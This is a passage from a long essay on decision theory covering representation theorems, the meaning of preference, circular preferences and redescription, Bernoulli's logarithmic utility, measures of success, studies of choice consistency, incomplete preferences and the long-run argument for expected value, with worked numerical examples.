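Realists can offer more guidance. If the woman knows how strongly she wants each outcome, she can learn something from the calculation. She can also be wrong by choosing an option that serves her desires badly. But realists need a way to measure desires that doesn't already assume people maximise expected utility. Suppose she demands a 15 percent chance of success before she will join the start-up. She may have little use for the extra money, or she may want it badly and hate taking risks. The gamble method gives the same number in both cases. Thoma notes that the realist's advice is useful only to people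 who can tell how strong their desires and beliefs are, for example by introspection.

Realists also have to explain why a rational person should go by the probability-weighted average of utility. Richard Pettigrew argues that if utility covers everything a person cares about, she should be guided by her best estimate of how much utility each option will bring. He relies on a result of Bruno de Finetti's, which Thoma summarises. If an estimate weights the possibilities by anything other than their probabilities, an estimate that uses the probabilities will be closer to the truth whatever happens. This is a good argument for estimating utility that way, but a cautious person could accept it and still care how bad the worst case is.

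### Other numbers for the same choices

A realist might hope to use a representation theorem to infer people's desires and beliefs from their choices. The theorem shows that we can describe a consistent person as maximising expected utility, but we may also be able to describe her in other ways. The philosopher Lyle Zynda gave an example in 2000, and Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (2026) sets it out in detail.

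Zynda replaces each probability p with 9p + 1, so that an impossible event gets 1 and a certain event gets 10. He also changes the rule. For each state, we multiply the utility of the outcome by the new number and then subtract the utility once. The start-up's chance of success, 0.1, becomes 1.9, and its chance of failure, 0.9, becomes 9.1. If the woman values only pay, the two jobs score as follows:

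- Start-up: (1.9 × 500,000 − 500,000) + (9.1 × 20,000 − 20,000) = 612,000
- Safe job: (1.9 × 60,000 − 60,000) + (9.1 × 60,000 − 60,000) = 540,000

These are nine times the ordinary expected values, 68,000 and 60,000. The same is true of any other gamble, so we can't tell from her preferences which set of numbers describes her beliefs. Zynda concluded that representation theorems alone can't show that people have, or should have, beliefs that obey the laws of probability. In 2011, Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg gave several arguments for the broader conclusion that the theorems alone can't be the basis of decision theory.

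Elliott replies that Zynda has only written the same beliefs on a different scale. We could record lengths so that laying two rods end to end multiplies their numbers instead of adding them. A rod one metre long might get 10, a rod two metres long 100, and the two together 1,000. This would be an odd way to measure, but the rods' lengths would not change. Similarly, a realist can treat 1.9 on Zynda's scale and 0.1 on the usual one as the same degree of belief.

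Elliott doesn't extend this reply to every alternative description. Consider again the walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Her values of 0 for getting wet, 5 for carrying an umbrella and 10 for staying dry without one favour taking the umbrella, by 5 to 4. Now imagine a second walker who thinks rain is only as likely as not, but cares more about how things go when it rains. Her utilities are 1.2 times the first walker's if it rains and 0.8 times if it doesn't:

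- Take the umbrella: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5
- Leave it at home: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4

The totals are the same as before, and they would be the same for any other choice that depends on the rain. On Elliott's account, however, these walkers have different psychologies. A change of format alone would turn each old number into a single new one, but here the 5 for staying dry with an umbrella has become 6 in the rain and 4 otherwise.

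A constructivist sees no difference between the walkers, since they have the same preferences. A realist thinks they have different beliefs about the weather, but has to find that out some other way than from which gambles they prefer, perhaps by asking them. Elliott's account helps say when two descriptions of a person mean the same thing. It is mostly about beliefs and doesn't provide a way to measure how much anyone wants something.

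### What counts as a preference?

Constructivists seem to assume less than realists, because nobody doubts that people have preferences. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, argues that ordinary preferences cannot supply the utilities. He accepts that a rational choice maximises the expectation of some kind of value, but he denies that this value is a measure of preference.

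One of his objections is that the theorems require far too many preferences. The traveller would have to rank every possible lottery over her holidays, and there are infinitely many of them. Defenders of the theory usually reply that a rational person only needs preferences that she could extend to all the lotteries without breaking the other axioms. But she could often do this in many ways, each with its own utilities. A constructivist then has to accept a whole family of scales, with no fact about which one is hers.

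Wedgwood's main argument is about what it means to prefer something. In ordinary English, it can mean liking it more. Someone may enjoy a friend's company because the friend is witty and also dislike it because he is heartless. These mixed feelings are rational, but they don't put a person's options in a consistent order.

Preferring something can also mean choosing it. Someone who likes cream in her coffee may choose it black on her doctor's orders. But what a person chooses can depend on what else is available. Suppose someone finds a career in the army and a career in the church both acceptable, and neither better. If he is then also offered the same army career with 500 dollars more pay, he will rule out the original army career but not the church. He now prefers the church to the original army career, which he didn't before, so no fixed pair of utilities can describe his choices.

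Some decision theorists use "preference" in a third sense, to mean a judgement that one thing is better than another. Wedgwood shows that this can't just be a belief about which is better. Suppose a patient is 51 percent confident that treatment A is better than treatment B by 1 unit, and 49 percent confident that B is better by 100 units. She should choose B, although she thinks A is probably better. We could avoid this problem by saying that she prefers whichever treatment has the higher expected goodness. Preferences in this sense would satisfy the axioms of consistency, but they would be determined entirely by her beliefs about goodness, so utility would be redundant. Wedgwood concludes that rational people maximise the expectation of a kind of goodness he calls "choiceworthiness".

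Wedgwood's list of meanings of "preference" may be too short. Daniel Hausman uses the word in what he admits is a technical sense, for a comparison that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. Wedgwood answers that he can't see how such a comparison differs from a value judgement. But someone can prefer one flavour of ice cream to another, all things considered, without believing that it is a better flavour.

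Choiceworthiness also needs a scale. Wedgwood grants that, for any familiar kind of goodness, it seems permissible to take 100 units for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201, even though the gamble has the higher expected value. Choiceworthiness therefore has to be a special kind of goodness, defined to fit the rule of maximizing expected value. Wedgwood says that much more work is needed to describe it, and until that is done, we know no more about where its numbers come from than we do about where utilities come from.

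### Maurice's holidays

A defender of utility could answer the army and church example by describing the options more fully. An army career might count as a different outcome when a better-paid one is available than when it isn't. The philosopher John Broome examined this kind of answer in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, using a character called Maurice. Mamou reconstructs the argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018).

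Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Like the self-torturer's preferences, his don't fit any utility scale. Maurice also seems easy to exploit. If he has booked a mountaineering trip, he should be willing to pay a little to exchange it for Rome, a little more to stay at home instead, and a little more again to go mountaineering. He would be back where he started, with less money. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

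Maurice can reply that he isn't going round in a circle. He is happy to stay at home when the alternative is Rome, but he would look like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering. These are two different outcomes, so he has four to rank:

| Outcome | A utility that fits |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, having turned down mountaineering | 0 |

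It is often right to describe outcomes more finely. Mamou reports an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest chooses a piece of fruit and leaves the other for her host. She takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. Offered a big apple and a small one, she politely takes the small one. Her choices make sense because taking the big apple is rude when the other fruit is a smaller apple, but not when it is an orange.

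But anyone can use this defence. As Thoma explains, if someone's preferences among three options form a circle, we can always break it by treating one option as two, depending on what it is compared with. Someone who is muddled could make the same claim as Maurice, and then nobody could ever violate transitivity. This is particularly bad for constructivists, because they ask only for consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry notes that some theorists accept the result and use expected utility theory to organise a description of someone's beliefs and desires. But if any preferences can be made to fit the theory, we can't use it to judge whether someone has chosen well.

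Broome suggests two ways to limit redescription. We could treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let Maurice distinguish outcomes as finely as he likes, but require him to be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. Either way, Maurice's defence succeeds only if it is rational to care about looking like a coward. If it isn't, his preferences are circular. We can't determine from the axioms alone whether it is rational.

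That is a problem for people Broome calls moderate Humeans, after David Hume. They think preferences are irrational only when they are inconsistent with one another. Mamou quotes Broome's conclusion in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". An extreme Humean allows any pattern of preferences.

Dreier tries to save the moderate position by using only Maurice's own attitudes. On his view, two outcomes are different if there are circumstances in which the person actually prefers one to the other. We can ask Maurice to imagine a choice between mountaineering and the version of staying at home in which he has turned down Rome. If he would rather stay at home, the alternative he turned down matters to him, and his preferences are rational. If he never noticed that his preferences form a circle, or noticed and didn't care,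 they are irrational.

Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who has the same preferences as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. She seems as sensible as Maurice, yet she fails the test because she has no reason to prefer any kind of staying at home to mountaineering. Dreier could instead ask her to compare being in Rome when she could have been at home with being in Rome when she could have been mountaineering. Mamou thinks this would make the test too demanding, because people would have to check every option against each of its alternatives, which means six combinations for three options and ninety for ten.

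Another proposal, from Philip Pettit, is to treat outcomes as different if they differ in some quality the person cares about. He doesn't define caring in terms of preferences between outcomes. Maurice passes this test easily if he cares about courage. But a constructivist would find it hard to adopt this proposal, since it relies on an attitude underlying a person's preferences.

Dreier and Pettit can rule out someone who is merely muddled, but not someone who sincerely cares about something pointless. Suppose Maurice's neighbour has the same preferences and explains that he dislikes staying at home when the alternative begins with the letter M. If he really cares about this, Dreier and Pettit have to accept his four outcomes. To reject those outcomes, we would have to judge that the first letter of an alternative is not worth caring about. Mamou argues that decision theory assumes a description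 already includes whatever matters to the person, and that we need a separate theory to say which descriptions are legitimate. That theory would have to make the same kind of judgement to exclude the neighbour's description.

Finer descriptions also interfere with the method of measuring utility. To place Rome on Maurice's new scale, we would offer him a choice between Rome and a lottery ticket. The ticket's prizes would be his best outcome, home having turned down Rome, and his worst, home having turned down mountaineering. But if he takes the ticket, he has turned down Rome, not mountaineering, so he can't win the worst outcome. Wedgwood considers this kind of problem fatal for anyone who thinks utilities only summarise preferences, because the theorems require every outcome to be a possible prize in every lottery. Dreier, however, is willing to rely on preferences between options that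 a person can only imagine choosing between. Maurice could then have a complete scale, though parts of it would rest on preferences he could never act on.

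## In what unit should success be counted?

If utilities only summarise preferences, Maurice could have a complete utility scale and still not know whether his holidays had gone well. Someone who wants to know how well her choices are turning out may therefore count something else. She could count money, since anyone can check the total, but in 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli explained why it is the wrong unit.

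### The St Petersburg game

Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus had described a puzzling game in 1713. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. She wins 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 ducats if it happens on the second, 4 on the third, and so on, with the prize doubling each time. Her expected winnings are:

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

This total grows without limit, so if value were just money, she should hand over everything she owns to play once, even though she has a three in four chance of winning at most 2 ducats.

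Bernoulli proposed that the value of a small gain is proportional to its size and inversely proportional to what the person already owns. One more ducat is then worth ten times as much to someone with 100 ducats as to someone with 1,000. Adding up many small gains of this kind produces a logarithm:

u(w) = b · log(w)

Here w is the person's total wealth and b is a positive constant. On this scale, every doubling of wealth is equally valuable. To find what a free game is worth to someone who owns w ducats, we look for the sure gain g that would be just as good:

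log(w + g) = ½ log(w + 1) + ¼ log(w + 2) + ⅛ log(w + 4) + …

| Ducats the player already owns | Sure gain as good as one free game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 |

Bernoulli also imagined a poor man who has a lottery ticket that is equally likely to win 20,000 ducats or nothing. He thought the poor man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. If success is counted in ducats, selling is a mistake, because the ticket is worth 10,000 on average. But if the poor man owns 1,000 ducats besides the ticket, then on the logarithmic scale keeping it is only as good as having about 4,583 ducats in total, and selling it leaves him with 10,000. For a buyer who owns 100,000, the purchase is as good as having about 100,500 in total, so he gains too.

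If the woman with two job offers has no savings, the start-up needs a 34 percent chance of success to be the better option on this logarithmic scale. It needed about 8 percent when she valued only pay, and 18 percent on the square-root scale, which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer had suggested in 1728 as his answer to the St Petersburg game. She can't discover which scale is right for her by studying money. Karl Menger also pointed out in 1934 that even on the logarithmic scale, the expected value of such a game becomes infinite again if the prizes grow fast enough.

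Bernoulli's scale measures what money does for a person, but he didn't explain what that is. If money is only a means, it should be possible to count the ends it serves.

### What money is for

Bentham would have measured success by pleasure. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Suppose a woman who wants to write a great novel enters the machine. It gives her the experience of writing one, and she enjoys every day. Measured by pleasure, she has done very well, even though she has not written the novel she set out to write.

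Defenders of pleasure reply that people may refuse the machine only because they are attached to the lives they have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and many chose to stay. This makes it less obvious that life in the machine is bad, though the woman still hasn't written a novel.

Counting satisfied preferences fits instrumental rationality better, because it takes a person's own goals as given. A preference is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it, whether or not she feels satisfied. Derek Parfit described a problem with this measure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a woman meets a sick stranger on a train and comes to want him to recover. They never meet again, and years later he recovers without her hearing of it. Her preference is satisfied, but his recovery doesn't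 seem to be one of her successes. We could count only her preferences about her own life, but that would leave out other people's happiness, which Yudkowsky thought a person could want to win.

Parfit's other problem is with adding up satisfied desires. In his example, a drug gives no pleasure and does no harm, but makes anyone who takes it wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose. If success were the total of satisfied desires, you should accept the drug and a lifetime's supply, because you could then satisfy thousands of strong desires that you don't have now. Parfit suggested counting only preferences about how one's life goes as a whole, and most people would prefer a life without the addiction. This helps with the drug, but not with people who have learned to want little. The economist Amartya Sen objected that someone who has been poor for a long time may give up hoping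 for more, and will then seem to be doing well.

Other philosophers list things they think are good for anyone, such as health, knowledge, friendship and achievement, and count how much of each a person has. They can easily explain what the woman in the machine is missing. But someone could have everything on the list and care about none of it, and a hermit who has no friends didn't want any. Such a list may describe a good life well, but it seems to me a poor measure of whether a person has reached her own goals.

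Anyone using a list also has to combine its items. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines a country's scores for health, education and the logarithm of income. Until 2010 it used the ordinary average of the three scores, and since then it has used the cube root of their product. Suppose one country scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another scores 0.68 on all three. The first country ranks higher under the old method, 0.70 to 0.68, but lower under the new one, 0.62 to 0.68.

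### Richer and less satisfied

The choice of unit would matter less if people who did well on one measure usually did well on the others. *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) describes a case where they didn't. The researchers followed graduating students from 11 colleges and universities through a year of job hunting, starting with 548 in November 2001. The students rated how well statements described them, such as one about checking other radio stations even when fairly happy with what they are hearing. The researchers called high scorers maximisers and low scorers satisficers, like the tenant looking for a flat.

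| | Maximisers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the accepted job (1 to 9) | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Negative feelings early in the search (1 to 9) | 5.54 | 4.81 |
| Negative feelings at the end (1 to 9) | 4.50 | 3.91 |

The maximisers earned 20 percent more and were less satisfied. Higher scorers still had higher salaries and lower satisfaction after the researchers allowed for university rank, grades and subject.

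We can't say which group did better overall without an exchange rate between money and satisfaction, and we can't work one out from the survey. The maximisers were ahead by $7,430 a year but behind by 0.56 points of satisfaction, so they did better only if a point is worth less than about $13,300 a year.

The study has other limits. Only 56 percent of the students answered the last survey, and the salary comparison seems to rest on about 125 people. The students were rating jobs they had not yet started. Iyengar and colleagues note that salary is only one measure of a successful job search and they didn't measure working conditions or chances of promotion.

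They also observed how students searched rather than assigning them different ways to search, so maximisers may simply be harder to please. One statement in the questionnaire, about having trouble finding clothes that one really loves, sounds more like being hard to please than like looking for the best. *Maximizing as a predictor of job satisfaction and performance*, which compares three such questionnaires, reports that many studies using the original found maximisers less satisfied with their lives, but that the link is disputed.

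### Does consistency pay?

If consistent preferences help people get what they want, consistent people should be better off by some measure. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested this in the Netherlands. According to a 2013 draft by Choi and colleagues, 1,182 adults made 25 choices each. In each round, a participant divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one, picked at random, would count. Points in one account cost more than points in the other, and the prices changed from round to round.

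Suppose that in one round a participant can have any amounts x and y in two accounts for which 2x + y = 100, and she chooses 40 and 20. She could have had 25 and 50, which is more in both accounts than 20 and 40, so she must prefer (40, 20) to (20, 40). In another round the rule is x + 2y = 100, and she chooses 20 and 40. She could have had 50 and 25, which is more in both accounts than 40 and 20, so she must prefer (20, 40) to (40, 20). No utility scale fits both choices. In each round, the pair she chose in the other round would have used only 80 percent of her budget, so she would score 0.8 on the researchers' measure, on which a perfectly consistent person scores 1.

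The researchers then compared these scores with wealth in 517 households. When the person who managed the household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had about 18 percent more wealth. Their other main estimates ranged from 15 to 19 percent. They allowed for income, education and occupation, and the result hardly changed when they also allowed for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan.

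This is evidence that the test measures something useful, but wealth is a questionable measure of success here. The consistency test assumes nothing about what is worth wanting, but the researchers did when they chose wealth as the outcome. A couple who spent their savings on their daughter's education would count as less successful than a couple who kept theirs. The study also can't show that consistency makes people wealthy, since some other trait could produce both.

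*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) casts doubt on the idea that consistency is a single ability. They gave a similar test to 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, and scored the same customers' meat and vegetable purchases over two years for consistency. The two scores were uncorrelated. In a separate experiment with 302 customers, consistency in dividing money between risky accounts was moderately correlated (0.41) with consistency in sharing money with a stranger.

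Noise in the supermarket data may explain part of this. Using a statistical test, Chen and colleagues could distinguish only 23 percent of the shoppers from people buying at random, compared with 77 percent in the experiment. A customer who buys more meat in winter may also look inconsistent even though she knows exactly what she likes.

*Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2007) measured the skill more broadly, combining people's results on seven decision tasks into one score. People with higher scores reported fewer bad outcomes of the kind that can follow from poor decisions, such as bankruptcy. *Adult – Decision Making Competence*, from the business school UBC Sauder, gives the correlation as 0.29, which means that differences in skill account for about 8 percent of the variation in outcomes.

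*Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, a 2015 follow-up by the same researchers, explains that the tasks were hypothetical and that people reported their own outcomes. Careful people may remember their mistakes differently from careless people. To combine such outcomes into a single score, someone also has to decide how many minor mishaps are as bad as a bankruptcy.

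In 2016, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, argued that there is little evidence that inconsistency costs people anything. They searched the literature for studies showing that it does:

| Kind of inconsistency | Publications found | What they reported about costs |
|---|---|---|
| Circular preferences, such as Maurice's | 107 | No example of a person being exploited repeatedly |
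| Choosing one gamble but putting a higher price on the other | 1,036 | Four studies tested for costs, and inconsistency or its cost fell sharply with trading |
| Changing one's choice when an irrelevant option is added | 200 | No actual costs |

They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look.

The four studies of gambles used trades like this one. A woman prefers ticket A to ticket B, but values B at $5 and A at $3. A trader sells her B for $5, swaps it for A, and buys A back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer. In one experiment, people's choices and prices conflicted in this way a third of the time at first, but less than 5 percent after nine rounds of such trades.

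Arkes and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for costs of inconsistency doesn't show that there are none, since few researchers had looked. The trading experiments seem to me to count slightly against their view. If people became consistent because they were losing money, their inconsistency was costing them money before they changed.

The damage may come from false beliefs rather than inconsistent ones. *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016) found no link between how consistent people's beliefs about a prostate cancer screening test were and how accurate they were. The participants were 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. People may sometimes have to choose between consistency and accuracy. *Accuracy and Coherence*, from the British Society for the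 Philosophy of Science, argues that a person may be rational to risk some inconsistency if avoiding it would make her less accurate.

These findings don't contradict the Dutch study, which couldn't test whether inconsistency causes losses.

### Scoring choices without outcomes

Sometimes nobody has a record of results to count. An analyst may have to decide which insurance claims need a closer look, for example, when there is no list of correct answers. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes scoring a decision maker in such cases by how closely its choices conform to a stated standard. He uses expected utility, without claiming that it is the only correct standard, and assumes that the probability of choosing option r is:

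P(r) = exp(α · V(r)) ÷ sum of exp(α · V(s)) over all available options s

V is an option's expected utility, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and α is the score. When α is 0, the decision maker chooses at random. As α rises, it chooses the option with the highest expected utility more reliably. For the woman with two offers, the safe job had a utility of 0.15 and the start-up an expected utility of 0.1. She would take the safe job 50 percent of the time if her α were 0, 62 percent if it were 10, and 99 percent if it were 100.

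Helzner demonstrates the method on two language models released in 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each handled insurance claims and bets on urns with partly unknown contents. He varied the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, and tested whether α changed with it. He found an effect in two of the four combinations of model and task, and considers the other two inconclusive. He doesn't claim to show that either model is more rational than the other.

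A high α means only that some combination of beliefs and goals would make good sense of the choices. It doesn't mean that things turned out well, or that the decision maker's actual beliefs and goals were sensible. The madman who wanted to start a nuclear war could score perfectly. A researcher also has to infer both beliefs and utilities from the same choices, and Helzner found that realistic amounts of data barely separate the two. The two walkers, for example, disagreed about the chance of rain but made identical choices.

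### Comparing different people

When Iyengar and colleagues compared average satisfaction, they assumed that a 7 from one student meant the same as a 7 from another. We can't assume this about utilities derived from gambles, because each person's scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing a holiday together:

| | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Total | Total if we double Ben's numbers |
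|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 10 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Mountains | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Ben's preferences are the same on both scales, but the sea has the higher total on one and the mountains on the other. To add Ann's and Ben's utilities, we need a further assumption about how their units compare.

If we give each person's best outcome a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0, we assume that everyone has the same amount at stake. A man choosing between two jams would then count for as much as a man deciding whether to have heart surgery.

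The economist John Harsanyi thought people could make the comparison by imagining life in each other's position, with each other's tastes, and asking which life they would prefer. He believed well-informed people would give the same answers because the same basic laws of psychology apply to everyone. But if Ann and Ben tried this and disagreed, we couldn't tell from their preferences alone which of them was right.

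Harsanyi also proved a theorem in 1955 about groups whose members all maximise expected utility. If the group also ranks options by expected utility, and is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, though the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

Measuring success in money doesn't avoid the problem. The constant b in Bernoulli's formula doesn't affect anyone's choices. But if Ann and Ben are equally wealthy and her b is twice his, an extra ducat is worth twice as much to her, and we can't learn this from the gambles they would accept.

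### A small raise

One person may also have goals that don't fit on a single scale. Suppose a woman could become a lawyer or a musician and, after careful thought, finds neither career better. If the two were equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. Now suppose the legal career paid an extra 1,000 a year. The higher pay clearly makes it better than the original legal career, but she still doesn't find it better than music. So the original careers can't have been equally good, even though neither was better.

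Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and Raz gave an influential version of it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). No utility function fits the woman's preferences, or those of Wedgwood's man choosing between the army and the church, because it would have to rank one career above the other or make them equal. Her preferences are incomplete, which violates the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Goods are incommensurable if nobody can place them on one common scale.

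Someone might try two careers for several years, learn everything she thinks relevant and still be unable to rank them. A sceptic can say that one career really is better and she just doesn't know which. That is often true of people choosing careers, but in her case the sceptic needs a reason to think she is missing some fact.

Broome explains this by treating "better than" as vague, like "bald". If he is right, there is no exact salary at which law becomes better than music, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald.

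The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls them "on a par". She compares Mozart with Michelangelo as creative artists, and imagines a very bad painter, Talentlessi, who is clearly worse than Mozart. We can imagine a series of painters from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. Chang thinks that such a small improvement can't turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't, so Michelangelo must be comparable with him too. Each step is plausible, but a series of plausible small steps can still lead to a bad conclusion, as it did for the self-torturer, who ended up in agony.

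### Using more than one scale

Engineers and economists have several ways to represent incomplete preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question the common use of utility functions to represent what people want from AI systems, partly because a utility function assumes complete preferences. The replacements they suggest include utilities with several numbers, utilities that are ranges, and partial orders, which are rankings that leave some pairs of options unranked.

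Suppose the legal career pays 90,000 a year and scores 2 out of 10 for artistic satisfaction, while music pays 40,000 and scores 8. The woman could keep the two numbers separate and call one career better only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Law with a raise of 1,000 is then better than law without it, and neither is better than music. But no raise, even ten million, could make law better than music, and most people's preferences aren't that incomplete.

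She can do better with a set of utility functions. Suppose she is sure that a point of artistic satisfaction is worth at least 5,000 a year to her and at most 12,000, but can't be more precise. Each value in that range gives a different utility function. The table shows the totals, in thousands, at the two ends:

| Career | A point is worth 5 | A point is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 40 + 8 × 5 = 80 | 40 + 8 × 12 = 136 |
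| Law | 90 + 2 × 5 = 100 | 90 + 2 × 12 = 114 |
| Law with a raise of 1,000 | 101 | 115 |
| Law with a raise of 25,000 | 125 | 139 |

She prefers one career to another only if it has the higher total on every function in the set. A raise of 1,000 therefore makes law better than it was without making it better than music, but a raise of 25,000 makes it better than music too. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent someone's preferences among gambles in this way if the preferences satisfy suitable versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms other than completeness.

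She has to compare the careers on one function at a time, not by their overall ranges. Law ranges from 100 to 114, and law with the small raise ranges from 101 to 115. Because these ranges overlap, she couldn't tell from them alone that the raise is an improvement.

The functions in a set may rank different options first, so she also needs a rule for choosing. A permissive rule allows any option unless some other option is better on every function. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which allows an option only if it is best on at least one function. Suppose she could also become an arts administrator, with pay of 60,000 and an artistic score of 5. This career totals 85 at one end of the range and 120 at the other. Law with the small raise beats it if a point is worth less than about 10,300, and music beats it if a point is worth more than about 6,700. At least one of them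 beats it at every value in the range, but neither beats it across the whole range, so the permissive rule allows it and Levi's rule doesn't.

Helzner's score can't cover preferences like these because it requires a single number for each option. He gives Levi's theory as an example of a standard entirely outside his method. Whether others could exploit someone with incomplete preferences is a separate question.

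Under either rule, the woman chooses badly if she takes the legal career without the raise when the raise was available. But suppose she becomes a musician, and her twin sister, with the same preferences and offers, takes the legal career with the small raise. By the standard they share, neither sister has done better than the other, and they haven't done equally well either.

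## Why judge a gamble by its average?

Even someone with a single, complete scale of value needs a way to judge an option that could turn out several ways. She could judge it by its worst outcome, its most likely outcome, or the average of its outcomes, weighted by probability. Expected utility theorists use the average, even though it may not be one of the possible outcomes. If the woman with two job offers cares only about pay, these theorists value the start-up at 68,000, although it will pay her either 500,000 or 20,000.

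If she built her scale from gambles, as the traveller did with her holidays, the average ranks her options correctly by construction, but the axioms that make the construction possible need a defence. If she can measure how much she values outcomes without considering gambles, as realists hope, the average itself needs a defence. One traditional defence appeals to the long run.

### Many small gambles

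If someone repeats a gamble many times and the results are independent, then by the law of large numbers her average gain per round will very probably be close to the gamble's expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the mathematician William Feller used this fact in 1968 to argue that maximising expected utility is a good policy.

The long run can be much longer than a career. Suppose the woman could choose every year between a safe job paying 60,000 and a new start-up with the same odds as before. If she always joined the start-up, her pay would average 68,000 a year in the long run. But over a forty-year career, she would have a 42 percent chance of earning less in total than in the safe job. Over a thousand years, the chance would still be about 4 percent.

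The argument also works only if the gambles are independent and their values add up. Medical treatments often aren't independent. A patient still ill after one course of antibiotics may have resistant bacteria, which make the next course more likely to fail. Values don't add up if each extra million is worth less to someone than the one before. And people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, with different possible outcomes each time.

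A defender can reply that a life contains thousands of different gambles, and the law of large numbers does cover mixtures of unlike gambles, provided no single one is large enough to swamp the rest. If a woman bets a pound on each of a thousand football matches and her house on one more, the small bets will roughly average out, but they won't make up for losing the house. The long-run argument therefore supports going by the average in small, repeated gambles, but gives no direct reason to do so in a single large one.

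Even when a gamble is repeated, some people expect too much from the repetition. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson recalls offering his lunch companions a coin-toss bet in which they would either win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would accept a hundred such bets.

| | Average gain | Largest possible loss | Chance of losing money |
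|---|---|---|---|
| One bet | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| A hundred bets | 5,000 | 10,000 | less than 0.1% |
| A hundred bets at one hundredth of the size | 50 | 100 | less than 0.1% |

Samuelson proved that the colleague was inconsistent if he would refuse a single toss no matter how much he had already won or lost. After 99 tosses he would want to refuse the last one, so a hundred tosses are worse for him than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none. The colleague had noticed that a hundred tosses made a loss very unlikely, but not that they made the largest possible loss a hundred times larger.

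Samuelson's colleague should have asked for the hundred small bets in the last row. Samuelson thinks insurance works the same way, protecting each owner of an insurance company by dividing the risks among more people, not by insuring more ships. He also notes a limit to his proof, which is that someone who would accept a single toss if he were a few thousand dollars richer might accept a long series without being inconsistent.

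### A bet that multiplies

The long-run argument fails in a more surprising way when gains multiply instead of adding up. Suppose a player's wealth rises by 50 percent whenever a fair coin lands heads and falls by 40 percent whenever it lands tails. A player who starts with 100 has 150 or 60 after one round, which averages 105. After two rounds there are four equally likely results:

| Tosses | Wealth |
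|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 225 |
| Heads, tails | 90 |
| Tails, heads | 90 |
| Tails, tails | 36 |

The average is now 110.25, up another 5 percent, but three of the four players have lost money. A player who gets equal numbers of heads and tails multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, so she loses about 5 percent a round.

After 100 rounds, the average wealth is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the original stake. The median player, who has seen 50 heads and 50 tails, has 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times her stake. A player needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, which happens about 14 percent of the time. Only about one player in a hundred does better than the average, and those few fortunes keep it so high.

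Players can do better by risking less. Someone who puts a quarter of her wealth into each round and holds back the rest gains 12.5 percent on heads and loses 10 percent on tails. No other fixed share gives her wealth a faster typical growth rate:

| After 100 rounds | Risks everything each round | Risks a quarter each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average wealth, as a multiple of the stake | 131 | 3.5 |
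| Median wealth, as a multiple of the stake | 0.005 | 1.9 |
| Chance of being ahead | 14% | 69% |

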